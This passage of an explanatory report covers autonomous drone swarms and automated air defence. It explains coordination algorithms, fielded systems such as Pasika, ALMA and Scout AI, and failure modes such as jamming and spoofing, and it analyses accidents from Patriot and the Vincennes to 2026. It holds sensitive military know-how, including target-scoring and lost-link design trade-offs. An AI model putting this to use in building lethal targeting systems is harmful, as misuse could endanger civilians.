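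If messages can eventually pass between all the drones, the algorithm guarantees that they will agree on a plan in which no two drones have the same task, but it guarantees only half the best possible total score. These guarantees hold only if the drones score tasks from the same information and adding one task never makes another more valuable. The second condition can fail in war. For example, jamming a radar may make a strike on a nearby target more worthwhile.

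Other auctions can find the best assignment. In a method by the engineer Dimitri Bertsekas, each site has a price, and each drone raises the price of its best site according to how much worse its next-best site is. Drone 1 would outbid drone 3 for site B because its alternative trip is much longer. This method takes more rounds of messages, and it guarantees the best assignment but not the best full routes.

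A learned policy replaces the explicit calculation with a neural network. Developers let simulated drones attempt a mission many thousands of times and adjust the network to make successful behaviour more likely. Training can use information about the whole fleet, although in flight each drone may need only its own sensor readings and messages from its neighbours. The network responds quickly and can learn tactics that are hard to write as rules. But there is normally no proof that two drones won't choose the same target, and the network may do badly in conditions that the simulator left out.

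| Method | Information needed during a mission | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Central planner | The state of every drone and task | Best assignment for the given costs; for routes, sometimes a limit on how far the plan is from the best |
| Consensus-based bundle algorithm | Each drone's own scores and its neighbours' lists of bids | No duplicated tasks and at least half the best score, under the conditions above |
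| Learned policy | Often only local sensor readings and messages | Usually none; developers rely on tests |

Designers can combine these methods. A central planner might set the routes before take-off, an auction might reassign tasks when a drone is lost, and a fixed rule might block a learned policy from making any move that would cause a collision.

### Systems in use and in trials

The table separates what software decided from what people decided in six systems. The Pasika and Swarmer rows draw on The Straits Times. The Nemyx row draws on a company announcement relayed by Prus in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. The British row comes from a summary of a Telegraph report on the Ukrainian news site izvestia.kiev.ua. The main source for the Swedish ALMA drone is Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, and the main source for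 Scout AI is Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*.

| System | Drones | Software decided | People decided | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Not published | The flight path to a set area, where the drones circle | The area, the targets and when to strike | In combat use |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | 3: one scout and two bombers | How the bombers attacked | The target, found with the scout | Reported in combat; up to 25 drones in tests |
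| Nemyx (United States) | 3 | How the drones carried out the strikes | The targets | Live-fire test, January 2026 |
| British trial | 8: two scouts and six others | How to search, and which objects to track as targets | Whether to attack | Simulated strike; funding undecided |
| ALMA (Sweden) | 1 | Which target to attack, and how to reach it | The limits of the mission and when to start it | Demonstration, winter 2026; no order yet |
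| Scout AI (United States) | More than one, plus a ground vehicle | The plan, each machine's part in it and when to detonate | The initial command | Demonstration; at least a year from deployment |

The two Ukrainian systems that have reached combat automate less than the word "swarm" suggests. Pasika, from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, handles the flying and the communication between drones, while the operator still identifies every target. This is useful because even a small drone can need up to six people to fly and maintain it. A drone operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Straits Times that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. This is one user's account, and the article gives no figures comparing Pasika with individually flown drones.

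Swarmer's first reported success, in September 2025, involved three drones. With two bombers and one target, there was little to decide about which drone should do what. The company's tests with 25 drones are harder, but they don't show how well the software would work against an enemy.

Nemyx, made by the US company Auterion, comes closer to assignment in the mathematical sense. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says the drones exchange messages to attack targets in order of priority, and that another drone takes over if one is lost. In the test at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used three drones to destroy three targets. According to The Straits Times, Ukraine may already be using this capability.

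Limited radio capacity is one reason combat swarms remain small. The drones usually share data over a mesh network, in which each one passes on its neighbours' messages. If every drone needs regular updates on every other, traffic grows roughly as fast as the number of pairs, even if a good network doesn't connect every pair directly. Three drones form 3 pairs, 25 form 300 and 300 form 44,850. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away. In March 2026, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. Swarms may have played a role, but hundreds of separate crews could also attack at the same time.

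In the British trial, held in Wales, eight quadcopters took off by themselves. Two flew ahead to scan the ground while the others tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column. An operator then approved a simulated bombing run. The developers insist that only a person can authorise an attack. Companies built the swarm in four months, and one of them, Applied Intuition, has flown more than 200 test flights. According to the report, the technology is being prepared for the British Army, but the company is still waiting for the defence ministry to decide on further funding.

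### One drone choosing among targets

Of the systems in the table, ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) chose its target most independently, but it was a single drone, not a fleet. The drone, from BAE Systems Bofors with software by the Swedish start-up Scaleout, searched for about 200 seconds and found several possible targets. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set the drone's limits and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by to take control. The drone also relied on a map drawn by people (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

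The mission did not depend on communication, according to Tom's Hardware, but the standby pilot could take over only through a working link. NATO's accelerator for new technology supported a Scaleout project with €100,000, training and access to test sites, which is a smaller role than the headlines imply.

In Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company explains how such a choice works. The account concerns a drone that it tested in the Swedish cold at −18°C, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. A small neural network finds vehicles in each camera image. The software then estimates their distance from their known size:

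**distance = focal length × real width / width in the image**

If a camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 6 metres wide that spans 30 pixels in the image is 200 metres away. If the network draws the box one pixel too wide, the estimate falls to about 194 metres. The software reduces such errors by averaging the estimates from many images, giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores. Scaleout says this brought the estimated position to within 1 to 2 metres of the true one.

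Next, a formula gives each vehicle a score, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. The possible targets in the test were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. The formula is ordinary arithmetic, and the people who set its weights decide in advance which kind of target matters most. The neural network classifies each object, so if it mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, the formula will score the lorry as a missile launcher.

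Scaleout says its design lets drones share detections, but it tested the full process on one aircraft and calls coordination between several drones the next step. A ranked list of targets would not be enough for that coordination, because if every drone attacks its own highest-scoring target, they may all attack the same one. The fleet would need an auction or some other way to assign targets.

### Planning with large language models

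Scout AI's demonstration in California used a different kind of planner, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). After someone entered a command, the model made a plan and sent instructions to models about a tenth its size on an off-road vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. Nobody intervened after the mission began.

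Scout AI's models belong to the same broad family as those behind chatbots, and the company retrains them for military planning. Such a planner could turn a loosely worded order into a series of tasks, which the Hungarian algorithm cannot do. But a fluent plan may still assign tasks badly, and the model's training does not guarantee that the plan will respect a battery limit. Separate software can check for both problems. The destruction of one truck is little evidence that such models are reliable or secure. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports this kind of experiment but warns that both qualities are difficult to verify.

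### The Pentagon's new command

The United States has had trouble coordinating drones on a larger scale. Its Replicator programme launched in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous air, land and sea systems by August 2025. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes field exercises in which the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate the vehicles. The programme also struggled to combine drones from several companies in one mission. This problem would affect any of the coordination methods, because bids or costs can be compared only if every manufacturer's drones report them in the same form.

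On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of autonomous systems across the armed forces. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants large numbers of cheap drones alongside advanced weapons. The command has no fleet of its own yet, and the announcement did not change which decisions software may make. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the command as a concept, with a deadline of 1 October 2027.

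Until then, Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, and the Navy SEAL Max Strasiser will lead the preparations, named Project Agincourt. President Donald Trump can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth described may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, already has a separate, regional Autonomous Warfare Command, which it announced in April (*SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

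In a letter of 19 October, reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser promise that the Pentagon will decide which systems to expand and which to cut based on their results in competitions, exercises and combat. The letter gives no date for the first tests. A useful test would be to fly the same mission with a coordinated fleet and with an equal number of individually flown drones, then compare the targets found, the drones lost, the mistaken attacks and the people needed.

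## How drone fleets go wrong

A drone fleet can fail even if every drone in it works properly. Each drone acts on its own information about the others, and that information may be wrong or out of date.

### When drones have different information

In the earlier example of three drones and three sites, the best plan sends drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A and drone 3 to C. Suppose drone 2 suffers a lost link, meaning that it can no longer communicate with its operator or the other drones. Its rule for this situation is to fly to its nearest site, which is A. Drones 1 and 3 follow a different rule, which treats a silent drone as destroyed and divides the sites again. With one site each they can watch only two, so their software compares the cheapest way to watch each pair:

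| Sites watched | Cheapest plan | Total flying time |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Drone 1 to A, drone 3 to B | 9 minutes |
| A and C | Drone 1 to A, drone 3 to C | 10 minutes |
| B and C | Drone 1 to B, drone 3 to C | 12 minutes |

The software picks A and B. Two drones now watch site A and none watches C, although every drone followed its rule.

The fault lies in the combination of rules, because treating a silent drone as destroyed would be harmless if silent drones always flew home. Here it would be better for drones 1 and 3 to assume that drone 2 is still on its way to A. They would then go to B and C, and the fleet would watch all three sites. If drone 2 had crashed, the fleet would still watch two sites, as many as if drones 1 and 3 had assumed it was destroyed, but no drone would watch A, which matters if A is the most important site.

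Sending more messages cannot completely solve this problem. Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that two parties can never be certain they have agreed on a plan if any message between them might get lost, because the sender of the last message doesn't know whether it arrived. Jamming can also split a large fleet into two groups that can't communicate. An auction can still stop drones in the same group from duplicating tasks, but both groups may send a drone to the same target.

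### Russia's V2U drones

Drones that coordinate by sight can make the same mistake. The Russian V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and flies 40 to 60 kilometres on batteries. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, while those recovered in October and November had no external communication system.

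V2Us apparently keep their order of attack by the colours on their wings, so one that loses sight of the drone ahead may take the wrong place. Suppose the red drone is assigned a missile launcher, the orange drone a radar and the yellow drone a command vehicle. Smoke hides the red drone from the orange one, so the orange drone takes its place and attacks the launcher. The yellow drone then takes the orange drone's place and attacks the radar. Two drones have attacked the launcher and none has attacked the command vehicle. As in the surveillance example, the software has treated a drone it could not detect as one that was gone. Air-defence fire could cause this error, because V2Us reportedly take evasive action when one of them is hit and then regroup.

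The evidence for this weakness is limited. The Straits Times describes it but gives no example from combat, and CSIS says the visual coordination itself is inferred from the drones' behaviour.

The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region, in May 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), he said the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. They formed a circle and then dived. CSIS says the group had left its planned mission. Without the Russian mission plan, it is hard to tell whether the software misclassified civilian vehicles as military or whether its instructions allowed it to attack any cluster of vehicles.

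### Jamming and false positions

Jamming drowns out radio signals. If it blocks the control link, the drone has to follow its lost-link rule. If it blocks satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and small errors build up quickly. For a constant error in measured acceleration:

**position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²**

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts a drone's estimate of its position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. The drone can correct the estimate by comparing its camera images with a stored map, but this works poorly over water or fresh snow.

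An enemy can also transmit false navigation signals, which make a receiver calculate the wrong position. If the signals shift every drone's calculated position by the same 200 metres, the drones stay a safe distance apart but all search the wrong place. If the signals reach only half the fleet, the drones' reported positions no longer show how far apart they are, and software that uses those reports to prevent collisions may steer drones into each other. Software can easily reject a sudden jump in position because it conflicts with the motion sensors' readings, but a slow drift is harder to tell from ordinary sensor error.

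Anduril had problems with the roughly 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones it sent to Ukraine early in the war. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the time, and that a newer model, the Ghost X, addressed them when it reached the front in December 2023.

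### What the objective leaves out

Planning software accounts only for what people put into its formula. In the lost-link example, drones 1 and 3 leave site C unwatched because it takes longest to reach, even if it is the site the commander cares about most. The commander could add a penalty for each unwatched site, such as 5 minutes for C and 1 minute for A or B. The totals would then be 9 + 5 = 14 minutes for watching A and B, 12 + 1 = 13 for B and C, and 10 + 1 = 11 for A and C, so the software would choose A and C.

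A fleet's scoring formula can also omit things that are harder to measure in minutes. A formula that rewards hits on vehicles and penalises lost drones ignores damage to a nearby hospital. One that counts sites visited gives a ten-second pass the same credit as an hour of watching. Planners can forbid strikes in certain areas, but this works only if they have anticipated the danger and their map is correct.

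### One mistake in every drone

The drones in a fleet often run the same recognition software, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Such mistakes become more common after a distribution shift, when conditions no longer match the training data. The US advocacy group ARI gives the example of Project Maven, whose image-recognition models were trained on data from US operations in Afghanistan. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the models were of little use for monitoring refugee movements there until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI argues that a model in a new environment can be wrong with high confidence without either the operator or the software detecting the error.

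A second and third drone may not catch the first one's mistake, just as extra warning sensors may not help if they share a cause of error. If each drone had an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a certain bus for a missile launcher, all three would make that mistake only once in 8,000 cases. But if they run the same network and view the bus from similar angles, all three could be wrong in close to 1 in 20 cases.

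Software faults follow the same pattern. Suppose each of 30 drone boats has an independent 2 per cent chance of stopping during an exercise. On average 0.6 boats stop, and the chance that ten or more stop is below one in a billion. If instead their shared software has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that stops all 30, the average is still 0.6, but the whole fleet stops in one exercise in 50.

### The US Navy's drone-boat tests

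The US Navy had several accidents with drone boats in 2025. In May, it tried to launch 30 that used Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them adrift and a hazard to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews towed boats to shore until 9 a.m. the next day.

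In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to Anduril, several boats had to be towed in because of a software fault, which was fixed before testing resumed. Idling when commands make no sense is a reasonable precaution for one boat, but a large group of idle boats can block the water around them.

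On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the captain from the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy halted the activity for a safety review but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command.

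In July, two drone boats collided off California. One, from either Saronic or BlackSea Technologies, stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, the other company's boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and revealed it on 20 August. According to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025), the moving boat had just hit a wave and seemed to stay on course afterwards.

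A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had contributed to both the June and July accidents. The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That explanation is plausible, because one program may keep planning as if a boat were following commands that another program has rejected. But it comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

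After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. Neither would discuss the contract, though L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

Other trial failures that year involved single aircraft. A Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany that began in January. Anduril attributed the crash to a rotor problem. In November, one of the company's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet in an Air Force test in Florida, and a second spiralled to the ground in a separate test. Anduril argues that such failures are a normal part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. This is a fair point, since tests are meant to find faults, but the public cannot judge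 how reliable the drones are without knowing how many tests failed.

### Problems that appear only in groups

Some faults occur only when drones fly together. Suppose two drones need to cover sites A and B, one each. Both drones are about equally far from the two sites, and each receives the other's plan a second late. Both set off for A. Each then learns that the other is going to A and switches to B, and a second later both switch back. They may keep doing this until their batteries run low. Designers can prevent it by letting the drone with the lower ID number keep its choice, or by allowing a switch only if it saves at least a minute. The second fix makes the fleet slower to respond when switching would help.

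A rule that is sensible for one drone can be dangerous for 50. If jamming cuts off the whole fleet at once and every drone returns to the launch point at the same altitude, they may collide there. A trial with two or three drones would probably not reveal the problem.

The British Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with its eight-drone swarm, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, and plans more through 2027. Lockheed Martin tested a defensive swarm against another swarm in September 2026. By the company's own account, reported in Mediafax's *Noul război*, its formation kept working when some drones briefly lost their connection. Such a brief, partial loss is an easier test than jamming that cuts off every drone.

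### What a drone does after it loses its link

A drone first has to determine that the link is lost. Suppose it expects a message every second and one in five goes missing at random. If it declares the link lost after three missed messages in a row, it will be wrong about four times in a ten-minute flight. If it waits for ten, it will be wrong about once in 20,000 such flights, but at 20 metres a second it will fly 200 metres before it reacts to a real loss.

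Designers then have four basic options:

| Response | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | Saves the drone and clears the area | Ends the mission, requires a reliable position and may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Hold by hovering, circling or idling | Gives the link time to recover | Uses up the battery and leaves the drone as an obstacle or an easy target |
| Land | Ends the flight quickly | May endanger people below or let the enemy capture the drone |
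| Continue | Completes the task despite jamming | Leaves nobody able to cancel an attack |

For an unarmed camera drone, continuing may be the safest choice, because the other drones can plan around its predictable route. For an armed drone, the safety of continuing depends largely on whether a person has already chosen the target. Russia's cheap Molniya attack drone continues even if the link fails, once its operator has locked onto a target. Its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background and steers the drone into it. CSIS notes that the software does not identify what kind of object this is. If it lost the target and began to follow a passing car, it could not detect the error, and without a link the operator could not correct it.

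A drone that loses its link can follow different rules at different stages, such as returning if the operator has not yet chosen a target and continuing if it is seconds from impact. The rest of the fleet then has to plan for both possibilities.

### Mission boundaries and time limits

A boundary limits where a drone may fly or attack, but the drone can obey it only if it can locate itself accurately. If its position estimate could be wrong by 300 metres, it has to stay 300 metres inside the line. In an area 2 kilometres square, this leaves a usable square 1.4 kilometres on each side, or about half the area. Designers who use a smaller margin accept a higher risk that the drone will cross the line.

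A time limit requires only a clock, so it still works when jamming blocks both the control link and satellite navigation. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and must stop after ten minutes can travel at most 12 kilometres in still air. The limit also reduces the chance that civilians arrive after the commander approves the mission. But it may expire just before a drone reaches a legitimate target, and the drone still needs a safe way to end its flight.

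### The case for autonomy under jamming

The best argument for more onboard autonomy is that it lets drones keep operating when jamming cuts their link to the operator. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, jamming reduced many drones' hit rates to 10 to 15 per cent. In a hypothetical example, jamming cuts off 70 of 100 drones as they approach their targets. If the 30 that keep their link hit 80 per cent of the time and the others always miss, there are 24 hits. If onboard guidance lets the other 70 hit 60 per cent of the time, the total rises to 66.

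Autonomy can also replace satellite navigation. Analysts at RUSI, a London defence think tank, explain in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* that a low-flying drone with a laser rangefinder can track its position by comparing the ground's contours with a stored map.

However, drones that hit something more often can still hit the wrong thing. If the guidance software switched to the wrong object on 5 per cent of the 70 disconnected drones, three or four would be heading for it with nobody able to stop them. ARI calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, but also warns that a mistake is most dangerous when no person can intervene. ARI is campaigning for legal limits on such weapons, but its point about lost links follows from how the weapons work.

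Most drones in the war have used autonomy for only part of a mission. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) judged that AI could let drones bypass jamming but that the broader AI revolution had not arrived. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise finds that AI in Ukraine improves tasks such as tracking a target or flying the last stretch, but typically does not handle the whole process from search to attack. The V2U drone appears to be an exception.

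### Public data on reliability

There is very little public data on how often drones fail, and even less on fleets. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. Anduril said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Ukraine's armed forces treat the performance of their weapons as restricted information. CSIS cites reports that Russia launched one Molniya model about 2,200 times in September 2025, but that count doesn't show how often the drone reaches the right target.

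Even so, the Pentagon is buying drones quickly. It plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second competition, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). At a later event, in November 2026, one company entered a prototype it had developed in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. Realistic testing has been hard to arrange. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reported in July 2025 that most commercial firms had no access to test sites with conditions like those in the field.

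The most detailed flight figures come from Anduril, which says one US Army brigade flew the Ghost X drone on nearly 400 sorties but does not say how many failed. If none of 400 flights had failed, the Army could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 0.75 per cent. Fleets need even more testing, because a swarm of eight drones makes 400 individual flights in only 50 missions. If the swarm completed all 50 without a fault, the Army could be equally confident only that it fails on fewer than about 6 per cent of missions.

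## Automated air and missile defence

Automated air defences have been in service since the 1980s, so there is more public evidence about their accidents than about drone fleet accidents. The US Army's Patriot system fires interceptor missiles from launchers on land at aircraft and ballistic missiles. The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radar, computers and weapons, does the same at sea.

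### From warning to interception

Once sensors are tracking an object, the defenders first have to identify it. Software compares its speed, height and path with those of known threats. It also sends a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Silence does not prove that the object is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off.

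The software then ranks the threats, mostly by how soon each will arrive and what it would hit. A missile heading for an airbase ranks above one that will land in a field.

Next, the software allocates interceptors to threats. This resembles the assignment of drones to tasks, except that a battery can fire several interceptors at one missile. Suppose ten missiles are approaching and each interceptor has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its target:

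| Method | Interceptors used, on average | Missiles that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Fire one at each missile | 10 | 2 |
| Fire two at each missile | 20 | 0.4 |
| Fire one at each, check the results, then fire one at each survivor | 12 | 0.4 |

The third method saves eight interceptors, but it works only if there is time for a second shot.

A person or the software then approves the engagement, and the battery fires. Afterwards, radar operators or software assess whether the interceptor destroyed its target, which can be hard to tell if large pieces of debris continue along the same path.

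### The time available to approve a shot

In an illustrative case, a radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, flying straight at the battery at 2 kilometres a second. Tracking it takes 5 seconds, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it:

**time to impact = 100 / 2 = 50 seconds**

**time to decide = 50 − 5 − 15 = 30 seconds**

If ten missiles arrive together and one operator approves each shot separately, the operator has 3 seconds for each. Even that is generous, because it allows the interceptor to hit the missile just before impact. Stricter requirements leave less:

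| Requirement | Time to decide | Time for each of ten missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the missile just before impact | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Hit it at least 20 kilometres away | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Allow 5 seconds to assess the first shot and 15 for a second interceptor's flight | 10 seconds | 1 second |

Requiring both the 20-kilometre distance and the second shot would leave no time to decide. A second operator would double the time for each missile. One operator could also approve all ten shots at once, but would not be checking each target individually.

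This pressure leads designers to replace human approval with human supervision. A supervised system fires unless the operator stops it, so it also engages targets that nobody has time to check. Suppose a battery's screen shows ten tracks identified as missiles, but one is a friendly aircraft that the software has misidentified. The operator always judges correctly but needs 6 seconds to check each track, so in 30 seconds he can check five, chosen at random. If the battery needs his approval to fire, it fails to engage an average of 4.5 of the nine real missiles. Under supervision it engages all nine, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it also fires at the friendly aircraft.

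Aircraft give operators more time to decide. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second takes 400 seconds to cover 100 kilometres, eight times as long as the missile. Designers could therefore let a battery fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for anything that flies like an aircraft. This would protect friendly aircraft only if the software could tell them from ballistic missiles.

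### Patriot and Aegis modes

Patriot has two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic, according to a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s. He describes it as one of the first US weapons to use what people now call lethal autonomy in combat. Aegis has more settings, and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four in his book *Army of None* (2018).

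| System and mode | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Tracks, identifies and ranks threats, and recommends engagements | Approves each engagement |
| Patriot, automatic | Does all this and fires | Can stop an engagement |
| Aegis, manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Chooses the target and directs the engagement |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Also automates part of the engagement, such as calculating how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
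| Aegis, Auto SM | Automates more of the steps before firing | Gives the final approval |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet preset rules | Can stop the firing |

An Aegis crew sets the rules for automatic mode in advance. A hypothetical rule might cover any object that approaches the ship at an altitude below 100 metres, flies faster than 300 metres a second and does not answer the IFF challenge. People still decide, but they do so when they write the rule, before they know what will meet its conditions.

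### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot radar also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar in response. Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same period. The two friendly aircraft therefore made up 18 per cent of the engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

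Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed one heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence.

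The board found several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the crew needed only those that Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognise general types of threat but not to spot false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to get information from headquarters. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) also lists the failed transponder, poor training and missing equipment in its account of the inquiries.

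The F/A-18 was lost in a different way. In Scharre's account, a Patriot unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Headquarters told the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the interceptors hit the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote a classified report on Patriot's performance and published a summary. As SpaceNews reports, the board concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also criticised the poor performance of identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Even so, it called Patriot a "substantial success".

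The summary reports nine Iraqi missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights, so the batteries faced the same base-rate problem as a warning network. If 1 in 1,000 of those flights had failed to answer an IFF challenge, 41 friendly aircraft would have appeared unidentified, more than four times the number of missiles. Speed and flight path normally distinguish an aircraft from a ballistic missile, but with so many flights, even a rare classification error was likely to occur.

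Giving operators more control would help only if they had better information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, but they relied on the computer's label and had no independent evidence to check it against.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire after his crew told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching. The main source is the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

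The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. One operator reported an IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport while the airliner flew on. Others in the crew reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as if to attack. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the ship fired two missiles at it.

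The ship's recordings show that Aegis had measured the flight correctly. The airliner was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, which had also tracked the aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

Fogarty's investigators attributed the misreading to stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit. The equipment's design may have made the error more likely. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude figures on a small display. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number, and the old number was later assigned to a distant US aircraft. Some later analysts think the crew looked up the old number and read out that aircraft's descent.

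The Vincennes incident is therefore evidence against the assumption that a human decision is safer than an automatic one. Software that used the recorded altitude would not have reported that the airliner was descending. But an automatic mode with crude rules might still have fired, because the airliner was flying towards a warship in combat and did not answer radio warnings.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

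On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says that Kuwaiti air defences shot the fighters down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It does not specify whether the fire came from the ground or the air.

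New Lines Magazine presented the shootdown as a warning about AI and wrote that most people blamed a Patriot battery. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited sources who said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. A former US pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. If so, a pilot probably fired it. The pilot might still have relied on a wrong label from a computer or a ground controller, but nobody has published evidence of that.

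In June, three Iranian pilots with their faces hidden claimed on state television that their own raid had confused the Kuwaitis (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). Their explanation is possible, but they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

In a second case, still under investigation, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, and a drone boat rescued its pilot. Investigators are considering friendly fire, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz under investigation* (2026). Raw Story's *US fighter jet crash takes humiliating turn* (2026) relays conflicting explanations. A US official at first suspected a surface-to-air missile, people familiar with an early review thought friendly fire likely, and Iran's military command blamed another F-16, but none of them mentioned an automated system.

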